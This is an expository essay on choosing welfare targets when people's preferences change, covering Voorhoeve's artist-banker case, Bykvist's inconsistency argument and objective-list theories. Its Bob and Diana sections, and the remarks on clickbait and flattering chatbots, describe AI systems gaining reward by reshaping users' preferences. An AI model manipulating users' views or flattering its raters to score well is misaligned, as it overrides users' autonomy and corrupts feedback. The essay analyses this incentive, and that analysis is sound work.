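# Capabilities, basic goods and open options as targets when preferences change

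## Why changing preferences are hard to serve

Governments, parents, trustees and some AI systems act on behalf of other people. Each needs a target, meaning a quantity it tries to increase, and the usual target is the satisfaction of the person's preferences. According to the theory behind this choice, called preference satisfaction, a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she prefers. This target is appealing because a government that uses it does not have to decide whether art is a better pursuit than banking, and a trustee who uses it cannot easily pass off his own tastes as the beneficiary's good.

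People's preferences change, sometimes because of the actions of someone who is trying to serve them. Parents who pay for ten years of violin lessons help to produce the child's wish to be a musician as well as responding to it. Anyone in this position must choose between serving the preferences a person has now and those she will have later, and her preferences can't settle the choice because the two sets differ. Philosophers and welfare economists have therefore looked for targets that depend less on what a person wants, chiefly objective goods, capabilities and open options. Researchers who design AI assistants now face the same choice.

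### Whether preferences really change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives four arguments that a person's underlying preferences can change, although some authors have argued that only surface preferences do. Social scientists have successfully explained shifts in behaviour by assuming that imitation, habit or parental influence alters what people want. Appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most adults can remember enjoying things that now bore them. Finally, ideas such as taste refinement and self-restraint make little sense unless a person's motives can change.

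These arguments vary in strength. We can redescribe a hungry man's craving as an unchanging preference for eating when hungry. The same redescription seems strained for a lawyer who joins a religious order and now thinks her old ambitions worthless. The problems discussed below come from changes like hers.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys extensive psychological evidence on how preferences change. Adolescents care more than older people about novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults put more weight on close relationships. After making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. This is a problem for any agent that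 plans to ask people what they want before acting, because the wording of the question affects the answer.

Some influence on preferences is welcome. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to develop tolerance and self-control in their pupils, and that public health agencies treat the desire to smoke as something to change. A ban on all influence over preferences would rule out much that most people want from both.

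Changing preferences have become a practical problem in software. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory across sessions, reports that such agents apply a stored preference as a standing instruction. It also reports that current preference benchmarks score adherence, and that none gives credit to an agent that rightly stops applying a preference the user once had. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of moral judgements that people gave over several sessions, lists a designer's options as following the latest preferences, following earlier ones, or combining them. Some participants relied on fewer features of the scenarios as the sessions went on. A designer would want to follow this change if the participants had arrived at settled views, but ignore it if they had stopped weighing all the information in front of them.

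### Theories of well-being and some definitions

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it, into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, or preference satisfaction. Their view is dominant today because welfare economists found pleasure hard to measure and thought they could infer preferences from people's choices. Objective list theorists name things, such as knowledge or friendship, that are good for a person whether or not she wants them. An item on such a list is a basic good if it is valuable in itself and not only as a means to something else. The families can overlap. For example, some philosophers hold that a listed good benefits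 a person only when she also enjoys or wants it.

Desire theorists have long had trouble saying which desires count when desires change over time. If only present desires count, a passing impulse can outweigh the rest of a life. If the total of satisfied desires over a whole life counts, the theory faces a case from Derek Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a drug gives its user a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking the drug brings no pleasure, going without it brings severe suffering, and the supply is free and certain. Each morning adds a satisfied desire to the total, but it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start. An agent that aimed to increase the total would have a reason to get people addicted.

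The debate over alternatives to preference satisfaction distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting in an election. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Her cousin in town, who could easily walk to the polls but decides to stay home, has the capability without the functioning.

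An option set, or menu, is the set of alternatives a person can choose among. In one example from the philosophical literature, monks have raised an orphan in seclusion, and he may now remain a monk, become a cook or become a gardener. His option set has three members, even though he has no real conception of two of them.

### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve states the problem most clearly in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. He starts by asking what public standard a society should use, for purposes of justice, to judge how well off its members are. He wants a standard that each person can recognise as covering what she wants for herself and that does not favour any particular conception of the good life. Richard Arneson had proposed preference satisfaction as the best fit for both demands, provided that the preferences are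 those a person would have for her own sake after calm, fully informed and error-free deliberation. Voorhoeve accepts this condition but argues that the proposal still fails.

His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school. There he would lose his artist's preferences and acquire a banker's, and he would then succeed in banking. Given his present preferences, Paul does not want this. He thinks a life devoted to art is better than any other, and he would not trade his love of art for wealth and recognition.

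Voorhoeve separates two kinds of preference. Paul's limited preferences rank situations while his tastes and values stay the same. They cover whether Paul, still loving art, would rather be a poor artist or a rich banker. His extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences, so they also cover whether he would rather be a poor artist who loves art or a rich banker who loves banking. Only extended preferences bear on the choice between art school and business school, because business school would change what he wants. The idea of extended preferences predates Voorhoeve. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, trace it to John Harsanyi's 1953 work on comparing the well-being of different people.

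The ratings run from 0 for the combination Paul considers worst to 1 for the one he considers best. With his artist's preferences, the worst is to be a struggling artist who has a banker's preferences, and the best is to be a successful artist who loves art. Lotteries between these extremes determine the ratings in between. For example, Paul rates his present life at 0.8 because he would be indifferent between keeping it and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best combination and a 0.2 chance of the worst.

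| Paul's possible life | Rating with artist's preferences | Rating with banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Successful artist who loves art | 1 | no figure |
| Struggling artist who loves art | 0.8 | no figure |
| Successful banker who loves banking | 0.3 | 1 |
| Struggling artist who would love banking | 0 | no figure |

To show why a theory of welfare should take extended preferences into account, Voorhoeve describes a person who does not care what she values. She could support a campaign against poverty, but she would not mind waking up tomorrow indifferent to the poor, so she is not committed to the cause. The same is largely true of love and friendship, which involve some effort to keep the attachment alive. Someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easy they are to satisfy would lack commitments too. A standard based only on limited preferences would therefore leave out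 people's interest in having the preferences they want to have, which is central to most lives.

A change in a person's limited preferences alone does not make them hard to serve. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and finds, when the day comes, that she has developed a taste for meat. It is clear which preference to honour, because at both times she ranks every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it yields. Her earlier self would agree that steak is better than fish once she has a taste for meat. The hungry man is another example. Paul's case is harder because he has no shared standard like the diner's pleasure. His artist's values and his banker's values disagree about which values it is good for him to have, and neither set contains a further standard that both would accept.

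### The dilemma

There are two obvious ways to judge Paul's possible lives by how well they satisfy his extended preferences. An adviser can use a moving standard, judging each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, or a frozen standard, judging every life by the preferences he has today.

By the moving standard, business school is good for Paul because it takes him from 0.8 to 1, but Paul himself sees a fall from 0.8 to 0.3. An adviser who follows this standard cannot treat Paul's wish to remain an artist as a reason in its own right. As long as bankers are easier to satisfy, anything that helps him sustain his love of art, such as time to paint or the company of other artists, will count for less than whatever would make him a banker. This is a serious failure for a theory whose main attraction was respect for a person's own view of his good.

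The frozen standard avoids the fault by taking Paul's present view as final. Suppose that he becomes a banker anyway and now rates his life at 1, the best possible. His adviser still rates it at 0.3, and she would score turning him back into a struggling artist as a gain of 0.5, while Paul would regard it as a loss. She is judging his life by values he no longer holds, and it is hard to see what authority the earlier Paul has over the later one.

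Voorhoeve stipulates that the change in Paul's preferences involves no coercion, oppression, damage to his reasoning or unduly narrow circumstances. This rules out the objection that his later view is tainted, perhaps because business school brainwashed him. The change might come about through friends or simply through the passage of time. The stipulation simplifies the case, but whether a change meets these conditions is often the hardest thing to establish in practice, particularly when the agent who benefits from the change helped to bring it about.

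Better information does not resolve the dilemma either, because both of Paul's outlooks are already the product of ideal deliberation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a software assistant serving the preferences a user would have with fuller knowledge can handle changes in her beliefs, but has no guidance when her values change.

A more technical objection is that the ratings may not be comparable. Each scale runs from the worst to the best combination as judged by one set of preferences, so the claim that 1 exceeds 0.8 assumes that the banker's best and the artist's best represent the same amount of welfare. Comparing two different people raises the same difficulty. But changing the scale would not fix the moving standard. If the banker's top rating were worth only 0.7 on the artist's scale, the adviser would tell Paul to stay in his studio, but she would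 agree with him only by luck, because she would still be comparing levels of satisfaction and giving no independent weight to which preferences he wants to have.

The problem also arises when people come to prefer the life they don't have, rather than growing fond of the one they do. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) begins with a person who will prefer to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. Each life is worse than the alternative when judged by the preferences the person would have while living it.

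In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her first instruction, it overrides what she wants now. Yet an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, and Alice may end up truly content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow.

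One compromise would be to average Paul's preferences, weighting each set by how long he holds it. Voorhoeve considers a Paul who has an artist's preferences for 30 years and then a banker's for 10. The average would count evening classes in art appreciation as good for the banker, even if he saw no value in them.

Over the forty years, the artist's preferences have a weight of three quarters and the banker's a weight of one quarter. Using the ratings above, the successful banker's life scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. The struggling artist's life scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if Paul the banker would rate it at zero. The average therefore favours returning a contented banker to life as a struggling artist, which is the same fault the frozen standard has.

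If the change comes earlier, so that each set of preferences lasts twenty years, and the banker still rates the artist's life at zero, the banker's life averages 0.65 and the artist's 0.4. An adviser who applies this average at the outset will recommend business school over the young man's objections, which is the same fault the moving standard has. On these figures, the average favors business school once the banker's preferences take up more than a third of the period. An agent could therefore alter the recommendation by speeding up the change.

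### Three tests for a target

These cases suggest three tests, though neither Voorhoeve nor Carroll and colleagues state them in this form. A target passes the stability test if it ranks a person's possible lives in the same order when her preferences change. It passes the influence test if it gives the agent no incentive to change her preferences. It passes the acceptance test if it leads to results that she can accept given her later preferences, even if she doesn't think they are the best possible.

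The influence test needs a more exact statement, because almost any action affects what people want. Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system's behaviour with a policy of doing nothing, under which a person's preferences would still develop, perhaps with some randomness. A target creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that target makes the preferences develop differently than they would under that policy of doing nothing. This definition covers patient teaching as well as manipulation, so a target that fails the test is suspect but may still be defensible.

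A target can do well on one test and badly on another. Pleasure, for example, provides the same measure before and after a person's tastes change, but an agent that aims at it has a reason to replace expensive tastes with cheap ones. Serving the preferences a person ends up with does well on the acceptance test, as contented Alice shows, but fails the influence test about as badly as any target can.

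The frozen standard is stable from the moment the agent adopts it, but it does not remove the influence incentive, even though no later preference can raise the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry will not make him happy, but he is not pursuing it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will urge him to pursue it. Once he lives as a poet he comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps urging him on. The assistant has changed Derek's preferences in the course of satisfying his initial ones, and the later Derek does not accept the result.

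A rule can pass the influence test by simply forbidding the system to influence preferences. Carroll and colleagues examine a rule under which the system serves a person's current preferences but may not alter how they would have developed without it. The rule fails the stability test because the ranking still shifts as the person changes, and in most of their examples it permits the system only to do nothing. They compare eight objectives in all and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

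Four candidate targets remain. The first is a repaired form of preference satisfaction, in which the agent serves only preferences that meet some further condition, such as surviving reflection. The second is a list of objective goods, which is the direction Voorhoeve takes. The third is capabilities, where the agent tries to widen what a person is really able to do and be, and lets her choose which of those opportunities to use. The fourth is the person's set of options, where the agent tries to keep alternatives open for whatever she may come to want.

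## Repairing the preference standard

Paul's dilemma counts against two simple ways of applying preference satisfaction, but the theory has strengths that its defenders have good reason to keep. Many welfare economists think that an adviser should defer to a person's own view of what is good for her and override it only in special circumstances. Preference satisfaction builds this deference into the target. Under any rival target, someone has to choose what else counts as good for people. If a person rejects that choice after careful thought, it is hard to see what entitles an adviser to tell her that her life is going well.

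The simplest version of the theory is false, as most of its defenders admit. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. A donor may want famine relief to succeed even if it leaves her worse off, and a thirsty man may want to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains bleach. A defender can reply by counting only a person's preferences about her own life and correcting her factual mistakes. Philosophers call this laundering preferences. The repairs below launder or combine preferences in different ways, and some were not designed for people whose values change.

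### Better information and less bias

Richard Arneson proposes counting only the preferences that a person would have after calm and fully informed deliberation. This handles the glass of bleach. It also handles some changes in preference, as Bykvist (2007) explains in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Suppose that a bachelor wants to marry but would stop favouring marriage once he had a wife. He wants to be married only if he will still want it at the time, so he might lose the wish if he knew how his attitude would change. His present and later preferences would then no longer conflict.

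Ideals are different. Someone who wants to be honest and healthy in later life wants this even if he will by then have become dishonest and lazy and no longer care. A believer who holds marriage sacred does not think its value depends on whether spouses continue to favour it. Knowing how their attitudes will change gives these people no reason to change their minds now, so a person's earlier and later selves may disagree even if both know all the relevant facts.

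A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining a person's ideal preferences as those she would have if she knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist objects that these preferences would merely track what is good and play no part in determining it. The result is effectively an objective list. The definition also gives no help in choosing between two equally desirable lives, since an ideal self of this kind would be indifferent between them.

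Idealised preferences are also hard to discover. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to do it. People could report what they want while in an ideal state of mind, but nobody can enter such a state, and one classic description of it requires omniscience. Or an AI system could infer idealised preferences from people's actual choices, but it would need a model of how people make mistakes.

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best option more reliably. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that the model treats errors as random noise, whereas people err in systematic ways, for instance by misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Learning the errors and the preferences together does not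 solve the problem, because the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences imperfectly and a person who is trying to frustrate them, and favouring simple explanations does not reliably distinguish the two. There may still be a fact about what someone would want under ideal conditions, but an agent cannot aim at it without first learning what it is.

Another repair corrects for a bias toward the status quo. People tend to come to prefer what they are likely to get. A clerk who expects to remain a clerk may lose interest in promotion, and a standard based on his preferences will then favor the job he already has. One way to remove this bias would be to ask how he would rank the two jobs if he did not know which one he would hold.

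But Nebel (2015) argues in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* that a bias toward the status quo is sometimes fully rational. In his view, theories that assess the rationality of preferences subjectively cannot plausibly condemn it. He also discusses an objective theory on which it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist. For example, a mother would not exchange her son for a more gifted child, even though she would have loved the other child as much had he been born instead. A correction that removed the clerk's resignation would also remove the mother's attachment, unless it could somehow distinguish the two.

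Correcting for this bias would not help with the marriage case from the previous section either. The person in that case always prefers the life they are not leading, so any bias is against the status quo.

### Bykvist's inconsistency argument

Bykvist discusses the marriage case alongside a choice of career. A philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In both cases the standard for judging the two lives depends on which one the person leads. Bykvist argues that the problem is more fundamental than a missing standard, because two principles that look harmless to a preference theorist contradict each other.

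He first separates preferring from favouring. A person favours something if she has a positive attitude toward it, such as being glad about it or motivated to bring it about. Most people prefer having no headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having a headache, and we would not say that its absence makes an ordinary afternoon positively good. A preference theorist therefore needs one principle for what is good and another for what is better:

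- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for a person if, and only if, she would favour it while leading it.
- **Dominance:** if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the preferred life is better for her.

Suppose Anna is deciding whether to marry. The figures below are Bykvist's, but the story is not. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent.

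| | Rating of the single life | Rating of the married life |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, if she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| Anna, if she marries | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. If Anna stays single, she will be indifferent to her life, so by World-Bound Well-Being the single life is not good for her.
2. If she marries, she will favour her life, so the married life is good for her.
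3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better than one that is, so the single life is not better for her.
4. She prefers the single life whether or not she marries, so by Dominance it is better for her.

The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and the order in which Anna ranks the two lives at any one time, so a critic cannot answer it by denying that a single woman's 2 and a married woman's 2 are comparable. Replacing Dominance with the principle that a person must prefer whatever is better for her does not help. The married life is good and the single life is neutral, so Anna ought to prefer being married, but she never does.

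Bykvist considers several alternatives to idealisation. One is to say only that the single life is better relative to one Anna and good relative to another. This is consistent, but it does not answer Anna's question about which life is better for her.

Another repair is to count only the person's actual attitudes. The philosopher's life is then best for him if he goes to Oxford, and the fiddler's life is best if he goes to Sweden. To use this advice, he would need to know already what he is going to do, and then he would have nothing left to deliberate about. If the theorist instead holds his actual attitudes fixed when assessing every alternative, the theory no longer accounts for how another life would change him.

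Many economists would rather drop talk of good lives and keep only comparisons. Bykvist replies with a person who would detest both of two lives if she led the first and love both if she led the second. She is indifferent between them either way, so a purely comparative theory has to rank them equally, although in one of them she would hate her life. With three lives, repeated use of Dominance can also produce a circle. Suppose that a woman would have the following rankings:

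| Where she lives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Oslo | Rome | Paris |
| Paris | Rome | Paris | Oslo |
| Oslo | Paris | Oslo | Rome |

She prefers Rome to Paris whether she lives in Rome or Paris, so Dominance ranks Rome above Paris. By the same reasoning, it ranks Paris above Oslo and Oslo above Rome. Her ranking in each city is transitive, but Dominance produces a cycle, so the theory doesn't identify a best city to move to.

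A theorist might also combine the attitudes of all the person's possible selves toward each life. For the woman who would detest or love both lives, the two selves' attitudes cancel out and the lives again come out equal. Or the theorist might subtract something for regret. If a woman rates her life at 20 but an unreachable alternative at 100, her life scores 20 − 80 = −60 on a simple version of this theory, so a life she strongly favours comes out as bad. Bykvist thinks the deduction is redundant, because a person's attitude to her life as a whole already reflects how much she regrets.

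Bykvist's own answer is to give up Dominance and let each possible self judge only the life she leads. Single Anna rates the single life at 0 and married Anna rates the married life at 6, so the married life is better for her, even though she would still rank the single life higher if she married. Bykvist calls this the diagonal view because the ratings it compares lie on the diagonal of a table like Anna's.

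The diagonal view is consistent, and it explains why the envy or scorn that people feel for lives they have never led seems a poor guide to their welfare. But when two possible selves both favour their own lives, the view requires comparing how strongly they do so. Bykvist suggests measuring each attitude by how much the person prefers her life to something she is indifferent to. That makes the comparison easier to state, but it remains open whether the two preferences share a unit.

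The diagonal view has a more serious fault as a target for an adviser, because it is the moving standard by which an adviser would send Paul to business school. Bykvist offers an account of what makes a life go better, and a person could accept it while denying that anyone else should maximise it on her behalf. But then the preference theorist still has to say what the adviser should aim at.

### Giving each self a weight

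To keep the argument simple, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew deals with changes within a life and proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

The weights need not match how long each self exists. Fixing them in advance removes one fault of the previous section's average, because an agent can no longer change the recommendation by speeding up the change in preferences. But someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide the outcome. In the earlier calculation, Paul the banker judged both careers and needed just over a third of the weight for business school to win. If only the selves that a career would produce may judge it, art school scores 0.8 and he needs more than five sevenths. A person can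 reasonably decide for herself what the weights are and which selves may judge, but an adviser who decides this for her is judging which of her selves matters, and preference satisfaction was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem for AI systems. Engineers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The system looks for a policy, or way of acting, that maximises the expected sum of those numbers. The reward function stands for what the user wants, and it never changes.

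Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates a step. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change both the world, from s to s′, and the person, from θ to θ′. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

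In this framework, a person can rate the same step differently in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous unless one policy is best by the ratings the person would give in every state they could reach. Recording the cognitive state, θ, as one more fact about the world does not remove the ambiguity, because the designer must still choose whether to rate a step by the person's state before it, after it or at some other time.

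In their main example, an AI system can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his ordinary outlook.

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob rates it, and every later one scores 100. Over n steps, converting him yields −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100n − 200, while leaving him alone yields 10n.

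| Number of steps | Total if the AI converts Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to convert Bob. The system doesn't have to be mistaken about what he wants, since he really will give the high ratings. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite cases in which the system's action can change a person once, irreversibly. If her long-run average rating after the change is higher than any average attainable without it, a system that adds up momentary ratings will have an influence incentive whenever it plans far enough ahead.

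A designer might respond by making the system plan only one or two steps ahead. This would save Bob but encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a high rating at once but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system will choose it unless it plans far enough ahead to account for that distrust. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

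The Bob case raises a problem that ignoring a conspiracy theorist's ratings would not fully solve, because Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same structure and numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at 100 and thinks the trainer should give them even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the system to leave Bob alone, although others would think the nudge paternalistic. No formula that takes only these numbers as input can recommend both nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone.

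A preference theorist can answer that the model leaves out the preferences that matter most, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Diana may want to be someone who exercises, and Bob may want not to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can express such preferences only indirectly. Adding them would distinguish the two cases if Diana and Bob kept them throughout. It would not help if Bob, once converted, were also glad of his conversion, as Paul would be if he became a banker.

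### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which ratings count. The middle columns below show the resulting recommendations for Bob over three or more steps, calculated from their numbers.

| Objective | Ratings that count | If Bob starts with his ordinary outlook | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's rating of each step at the time | Convert him | Keep him converted | Favours changes that make people easier to satisfy |
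| Final reward | His ratings at the end, applied to every step | Convert him | Keep him converted | Gives his earlier selves no say |
| Initial reward | His ratings at the start, applied to every step | Leave him alone | Keep him converted | Can lock in his starting outlook |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings he would have had at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Show one more theory, then stop | Cannot aim at a better outlook than he would have reached alone |
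| Constrained real-time reward | His rating at the time, with no influence on his outlook allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | His rating of the current step only | Leave him alone | Keep him converted | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The ratings of one outlook that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | The designer must decide which outlook is right |
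| ParetoUD | The ratings of every outlook he could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of finished answers, which resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training helps explain why chatbots flatter people, because a system can earn a good judgement by winning over the person judging it.

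ParetoUD is their own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among such policies, the system picks one that can't be changed to raise one self's rating without lowering another's. The rule doesn't require comparing Bob's two scales, because it only compares ratings made by the same self. It also permits some influence, provided every self approves.

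No influence on Bob passes, because each conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing by ordinary Bob's ratings, so he would veto even one. By the same reasoning, the trainer can never nudge Diana.

The rule can also block help that involves no influence. Suppose the system could warn Bob about storms without affecting his outlook. Ordinary Bob rates a warning at 15 and inaction at 10. A conspiracy-theorist Bob who suspects the forecasters might rate a warning at −120 and inaction at −100. The system must then withhold the warning, even if Bob has never seen a conspiracy theory, because the rule counts the preferences of every self that the system could bring about. This conflicts with Bykvist's view that a self's preferences don't count when judging lives it does not lead.

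The conspiracy theorist cannot veto inaction, however much he hates it. The rule guarantees only that no self will think the system worse than having no system, and the more varied a person's possible selves are, the less the system can do for her. A designer who finds this too cautious has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. More data about what people want would not settle that question, because it remains even when the system knows every reachable reward function and how each arises, as Carroll and colleagues assume. Real systems would have to learn these things.

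### Standards for assistants and for public policy

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that designers stop treating a user's preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants. It criticises four assumptions common in AI research: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for trading those values off. A score learned in one setting may therefore be a poor guide in another.

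The paper would still allow systems to learn a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. A general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant that everyone with a stake in them has negotiated and agreed on. A standard against telling users falsehoods would protect Bob without any need to calculate his future ratings.

A preference theorist can accept much of this. Professional standards already limit what lawyers and doctors may do for their clients, and the clients' wishes still guide most of the work within those limits. She can add that people agree to such standards partly because of what they prefer, so preferences still help set the rules even if they no longer decide each case. That defence is weaker if the assistants also influence which standards people prefer.

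Economists face the same problem when they assess national policies. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (2022) reports that policies which changed people's preferences toward active travel, such as cycling, and plant-based diets could increase the net benefits of moving to zero emissions. To calculate those benefits, an economist has to decide whether to use people's preferences from before or after the change. Giving up a car may be a large loss to a commuter now but no loss once he enjoys cycling.

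VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* notes that economists have developed several precise methods for assessing welfare when policy shapes preferences, and that these reach different conclusions. It also warns that special interest groups could shape preferences for their own benefit. A welfare measure based on the resulting preferences might then count a successful lobbying campaign as a gain for the public.

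### What a defender of preferences can still say

According to *Preferences versus Opportunities* (2022), several authors now want to base welfare economics on people's opportunities rather than on the satisfaction of their preferences. A defender of preferences has reason to hesitate before joining them, because a person's possible selves agree in many ordinary decisions. Paul the artist and Paul the banker would both want an adviser to fix a broken boiler, and preference satisfaction explains why she should.

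For the harder decisions, the defender can deny that any theory will identify a single best policy. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help one another acceptably without a unified account of how to serve someone whose preferences change. If acceptable help is also the right standard for an AI system or a government, a preference-based target with some sensible restrictions might meet it, even though each of the eight objectives fails in some cases.

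She can also point out that it is hard to keep preferences out of a rival theory. Suppose an objective list ranks a life in art and a life in banking as equally worthwhile. The adviser will probably break the tie by asking Paul which he prefers, and the answer will depend on which version of Paul she asks. Bykvist notes that his problem also arises for theories that combine objective worth with a person's endorsement and use preferences to choose between equally worthy lives.

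The cases of Bob and Diana are the best evidence for the other side. Under a target that included knowledge and health, the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana. Preference ratings alone cannot establish this. But the converted Bob believes he knows the truth, so the system would have to overrule him about what counts as knowledge. A defender of preferences can reasonably doubt that such a target would do better than her own whenever people disagree about what is good for them.

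## Objective lists of goods

An objective list theorist can say that Bob is worse off as a conspiracy theorist because he has lost knowledge, however much he enjoys his new beliefs. Parfit (1984) gives the classic statement of this view in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. His examples of good things include moral goodness, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity.

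A list theorist and a preference theorist may agree that deception is bad for almost everyone but disagree about why. The preference theorist thinks it is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, whereas the list theorist thinks they have that preference because deception is bad for them.

Strange preferences make the disagreement clear. Parfit borrows a case from John Rawls in which a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. If his fully informed preferences determine what is good for him, counting grass may well be the best life for him. *The Elements of Well-Being* mentions a person who wants, for its own sake, to turn on as many radios as possible. A preference theorist could reply that no well-informed person wants such things. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who admits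 that such a man would be badly off accepts that something besides his preferences determines how well his life goes.

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, considers a woman who would want to learn French if she fully understood how it would change her life. She probably has a reason to learn it, but Scanlon asks what her hypothetical desire adds to that reason. People deciding what to do usually think about what makes an option desirable, such as being able to talk to their neighbours in Lyon, and seldom about the fact that they desire it.

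Scanlon also counts changing desires among the problems for desire theories. If the benefit of getting what one wants were the pleasure of knowing that one had got it, it would make sense to give a person's later desire authority over an earlier one, because she still has the later desire when it is satisfied. But a desire theorist thinks the benefit is simply that the world is as she wants it to be, which makes it less clear why the later desire should take priority.

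### Which goods, and how to test them

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis drew up one of the best-known lists. He regards his seven goods as equally fundamental and denies that they share a common measure. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) and Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) defend shorter lists.

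| Author | Goods on the list |
|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (ordering one's own life intelligently), religion |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Rice (examples) | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure |

Critics say that such lists are arbitrary because nothing explains why these items are on them and others are not. Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being leaves something unexplained. He compares a list to the Ten Commandments, which state what is wrong without explaining what makes it wrong. Hedonism is then a list with one item, since hedonists have no obvious further account of why pleasure benefits people. Desire theorists likewise have no obvious further account of why getting what one wants benefits people.

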